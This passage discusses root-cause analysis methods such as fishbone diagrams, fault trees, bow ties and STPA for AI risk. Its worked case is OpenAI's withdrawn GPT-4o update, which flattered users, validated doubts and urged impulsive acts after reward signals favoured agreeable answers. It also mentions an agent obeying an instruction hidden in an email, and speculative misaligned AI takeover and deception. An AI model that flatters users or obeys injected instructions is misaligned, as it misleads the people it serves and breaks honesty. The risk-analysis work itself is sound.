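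Doggett noticed that most groups had a member who either led or dominated the work. Groups with a leader considered each person's contribution and did not treat disagreement as a threat. Groups with a dominant member discouraged discussion, so a student who knew of another cause had less reason to mention it. Doggett recommends a facilitator who can draw out conflicting views. He also sees a weakness in the fishbone itself. Unlike the current reality tree, it has no rules for checking the logic of each link, and it depends on how thorough the group is. He suggests that fishbone users also need some training in critical evaluation.

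A company can also find a cause and fail to deal with it. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, 22 of the 35 developers described the engineering costs of reducing risks, and 10 said that this work competed with business priorities. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts built by other teams, or in areas they did not see as their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability in its code. The developer's team knew exactly where the problem was, but had to look for a workaround because fixing it was "not a priority" for the other team.

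## Can the method handle the causes of AI risk?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the new version flattered users. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which an outsider can use to draw a fishbone diagram of the failure.

### The GPT-4o update as a fishbone

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

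The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and gave essentially one cause, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and gave many more, some of which concern reward signals. During part of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

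Every cause in the following diagram comes from one of the two accounts.

- **Head: the updated model flatters users**
  - Training signals
    - A new reward signal used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT
      - Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers
    - The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check
    - The company focused too much on short-term feedback
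    - Fresher data may have contributed
  - Evaluation
    - Tests on prepared datasets were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy
    - No pre-release test tracked sycophancy
      - Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not reached the release process
    - Trials with a small number of users did not measure it in enough detail
  - Release decisions
    - Managers gave good user results more weight than expert testers' doubts
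    - Problems with a model's personality did not block a launch
      - The review of general behaviour was less formal than the review of other safety risks
  - Product features
    - Memory of earlier conversations may make sycophancy worse in some cases

The diagram shows that training was only part of the problem. A diagram based on the first account alone would have listed causes on one bone and none under evaluation or release decisions, and a reader might have concluded that OpenAI only needed to adjust its use of feedback. Of the six process improvements OpenAI announced in the second account, five concern testing or approval and one concerns communication.

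Drawing the diagram also shows that its causes answer two separate questions. Those under training signals explain why the model flattered people, and those under evaluation and release decisions explain why nobody stopped it. A careful team would probably reword the head as "a flattering model reaches users" to cover both.

The diagram doesn't show the combined effect of the changes, which OpenAI stressed in its explanation. The company tests many adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial, but OpenAI wrote that they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The diagram shows the user ratings, the fresher data and the memory feature as separate lines, two on one bone and one on another, so a reviewer who checked each line against its own test results could cross off all three.

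The diagram is missing a second connection, between two entries on different bones. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in trials with users. If it used them here, the same kind of feedback that pushed the model towards flattery also helped persuade the company that the model was good.

### Causes that only work together

A fishbone diagram looks the same whether one cause is enough to produce a failure or all of them are needed, but the probability of failure can differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that an update could have three independent faults, each with a probability of 0.1. If any one fault is enough to make the model flatter users, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If all three are necessary, it is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the first probability is 271 times the second.

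The difference also affects what a company should do. Removing one fault reduces the probability from 0.271 to 0.19 if any fault is enough, and from 0.001 to zero if all three are necessary. In the second case, the company can remove whichever fault is cheapest to fix.

The probability of failure also depends on whether the faults are independent. If the three faults always occur together, perhaps because they come from the same mistaken assumption, that probability is 0.1 whether one fault is enough or all three are necessary. A team that assumed independence would then have underestimated the risk by a factor of 100 where all three are necessary.

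### Loops, categories and familiar causes

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the fishbone method leaves out feedback loops, and consider it unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as competition between AI companies. If one company shortens its testing to release a model sooner, a rival may do the same to keep up, and the first company may then cut its testing again. A diagram of the first company's rushed release can include "a competitor released early" as a cause, but it can't show that the company's own haste contributed to the competitor's early release.

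Loops can also arise inside a single product. If a company keeps training on new user ratings, a flattering model may earn good ratings that make the next version more flattering. Koessler and Schuett propose adding a causal map. This works for a team that already suspects a loop, but the fishbone won't prompt anyone to look for one.

An AI company is less likely to miss a category if it takes its diagram's bones from work on AI failures instead of from manufacturing. Gipiškis and colleagues sort their catalogue of risk sources under headings that include data, training, fine-tuning, evaluation, attacks, deployment and cybersecurity. They also designed it as a checklist, so a team could finish its own diagram and then check the catalogue for anything it had missed. They warn that the list is not exhaustive.

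Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer another set, which they built for incidents but also recommend for events that could plausibly lead to one:

- **System factors:** training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects a model to its tools
- **Contextual factors:** how the user defines the task, the tools available, and the information the agent receives
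- **Cognitive errors:** failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a suitable action or to carry it out

These categories suit AI agents much better than machinery and manpower do, but they don't all belong at the same level of the diagram. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the immediate causes of an incident, and trace those errors to the system and its context. A team could therefore enter "the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email" as a cause, and the lack of a filter for such instructions as its sub-cause.

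None of these categories covers testing a model or approving its release, so a team that used them for the GPT-4o update would have no obvious place for about half of the causes. A company's own safety framework may have gaps too. Ziosi and colleagues find that many of these frameworks focus on models' capabilities and tendencies, and deal less systematically with the access and tools models have and the setting in which people use them. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two classifications of catastrophic risks, because any single one will probably miss something. For the same reason, it makes sense to use at least two sets of categories for the bones of a fishbone diagram.

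Even with better categories, experts may list only the causes they already know. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so a meeting about why a model might flatter people would probably have produced little new. But an evaluation bone could have led somebody to ask which pre-release test would catch the problem, and no such test existed. For this to work, the meeting has to include people who know the release process as well as people who study the model.

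### Causes that nobody can name

A fishbone diagram can only contain causes that someone can describe, and the people who built an AI system may be unable to describe the causes of its failures. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause of the GPT-4o failure was not obvious even to OpenAI, and they describe scientific understanding of how some system factors lead to bad behaviour as preliminary. An agent's written reasoning can supply clues, but it does not always match the process that produced the agent's actions.

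A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), argues that risk management does not have to be a black box just because the model is one. This has some merit. OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing which change caused the problem, because doing so removed all of them. A developer can also investigate without examining the model's internals, by training versions with and without each change. Three changes give eight combinations, and comparing them would show whether the changes did harm singly or together, although training them all would be expensive for a large model.

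However, restoring an old version only works if a safe one exists and the harm can still be reversed. Knowing which change caused the flattery also would not explain what had happened inside the model. The diagram should list such a cause as "unknown", with a note of the test that might narrow it down.

### Methods made for simpler systems

Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, can strain methods engineers developed for "bounded, deterministic systems". An aircraft tyre is a fairly good example of a bounded system because it has one job and a known range of loads. People can ask a chatbot about almost anything, and it may answer the same question differently the next time.

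The methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries assume that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption is a problem for large language models, which operate in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic, and can fail in ways that hide the error.

This objection applies most strongly to methods that calculate a probability, because leaving out a type of failure makes the result wrong. A fishbone diagram doesn't calculate a probability, and a team can add causes as it finds them, but the diagram can still be badly incomplete. A narrow head helps, since "the updated model flatters users" has far fewer possible causes than "AI harms society".

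Researchers are also adapting the older methods. Jackson and colleagues describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, access and areas of impact. Assessors trace routes forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that make them possible. Tracing forward could find harms that nobody had thought to put at the head of a fishbone diagram. Ziosi and colleagues still list complex interactions and unknown risks as an open problem, so switching to a newer technique does not resolve their objection.

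### What other techniques add and cost

For new and complex issues, Koessler and Schuett recommend using several techniques together. Four of the alternatives make up for different weaknesses of the fishbone.

| Technique | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal map | Links between causes on different bones, including loops | It needs a capable facilitator and normally gives no likelihoods |
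| Fault tree | Gates that show which causes must occur together | It reduces each cause to an event that either happens or does not |
| Bow tie diagram | Consequences, and safeguards before and after the event | It leaves out interactions, and its safeguards may not work as drawn |
| STPA | Unsafe decisions and interactions in which no part breaks | It takes a long time to learn and apply, and has no standard procedure |

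For the GPT-4o update, a causal map could show the shared weakness with one arrow from users' ratings to the training and another to the trials. Koessler and Schuett cite two earlier uses of causal maps in AI. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) mapped the milestones that might lead to transformative AI, and Losi (2023) mapped feedback loops in AI regulation, including one in which ineffective rules reduce support for new ones.

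A fault tree would separate the two questions in the fishbone's head, because flattery could reach users only if the training produced a flattering model AND the review let it through. The team would then have to choose an AND or an OR gate for the individual changes to the model. OpenAI's account doesn't give enough information to choose, and having to admit that is useful. But the influence of a reward signal is a matter of degree, which neither gate describes well.

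Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, use smoking to illustrate a related problem. Some people get lung cancer without smoking, so requiring a strict chain from cause to effect would imply that smoking doesn't cause it. Bayesian networks avoid this by letting a cause raise the probability of an effect without guaranteeing it. Jackson and colleagues discuss a recent proposal to use these networks to set limits on AI risk. They note that the networks can take in new evidence from tests and incidents, but that experts find it difficult to supply reliable probabilities.

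In a bow tie diagram, OpenAI's tests and expert reviewers would appear as safeguards that failed, separate from the causes in training. The other side would show the harm to users, along with the monitoring, the changed instructions and the return to the old version that limited it. The IBM developers in the interview study drew this kind of diagram for AI agents. Ziosi and colleagues warn that there is very little evidence on how well many AI safeguards work, so a row of them on a bow tie diagram may suggest more protection than they provide.

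STPA would treat the release as a decision by a controller, meaning any person or machine that acts on a process and receives information back from it. The team would ask when approving an update is unsafe, and what could lead a manager to approve it anyway. In this case, the managers received mostly favourable information because the tests did not measure sycophancy. They could have followed their procedure correctly and still released the model. Mylius (2025) concludes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the technique can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

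### The case against a single root cause

STPA grew out of a broader criticism of how engineers explain accidents. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that traditional tools such as fault trees and bow ties treat an accident as a chain of failures. In modern systems, she writes, accidents increasingly come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Software, for instance, often causes harm by doing what its developers wanted in a situation where that is unsafe. The GPT-4o update fits this description fairly well, since the new reward signal did reward answers that users liked.

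*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course slides, calls the search for one underlying cause "root cause seduction". The search gives investigators an illusion of control, and they keep fixing symptoms while the same accident recurs. The main example is a Comair flight that took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, nothing on the aircraft had failed, and the obvious explanation was pilot error.

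The pilots' airport chart did not match the taxi route, which had changed during construction work. The airline had no set procedure for checking the compass heading against the runway. A single tired controller was doing two jobs and cleared the plane for take-off without confirming where it was. An investigator who stopped at pilot error might have recommended more training and left the chart as it was.

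Dekker's *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, describes the factors behind an accident as "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". The invented example fits this description, since all three faults have to be present. If each factor is necessary, preventing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so choosing one as the root cause is largely arbitrary.

The criticism applies more to a common way of using the fishbone diagram than to the diagram itself. The diagram has room for many causes, but this is lost if the team picks one at the end and forgets the rest. From Leveson's point of view, Doggett's experiment was a poor test of the fishbone because Doggett judged groups by whether they named a root cause.

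Leveson also distinguishes the events of an accident, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions to exist. In the GPT-4o case, the new reward signal was a condition, while the rule that personality problems did not block a launch was a systemic factor. Changing that rule could also prevent failures unrelated to flattery. A team drawing a fishbone has to work out for itself which causes could also lead to other failures.

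Leveson helped to develop STPA, so she is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. Koessler and Schuett report that STPA's inventors say it finds more causes than other techniques. They add that this advantage is still disputed and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. Leveson herself writes that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools are only beginning.

A fishbone diagram is also a practical first step when a company releases updates often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An STPA team would have to model how the company controls its releases before it could find any unsafe decisions, although it could reuse much of that model for later updates. A fishbone diagram takes one meeting and could at least show that nobody had planned a test for a known problem. However, the company might treat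 this first pass as the whole assessment.

### Explaining a failure and imagining one

The GPT-4o diagram also benefits from hindsight. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This now looks like a warning, but at the time it was a vague impression that contrasted with good test results, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The MIT slides advise investigators to ask why people's decisions made sense to them at the time. A team looking ahead faces an equivalent difficulty, because its diagram will list the important cause among many others that turn out not to matter.

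OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment even though it had training records, test results and an earlier version of the model to compare. A team that puts "takeover by a misaligned power-seeking AI" at the head of the diagram has no past event to examine. It may be able to test for some of the causes, such as a model's tendency to deceive people, but it can't check whether they would combine to produce a takeover. That part of the diagram would remain speculative however many layers of sub-causes the team added.

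Past incidents can suggest some entries, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attracted the most public attention over the most likely or severe ones. They list finding unprecedented events as another open problem. A fishbone diagram doesn't help find these events, because someone has to think of an event before the team can write it at the head of the diagram.
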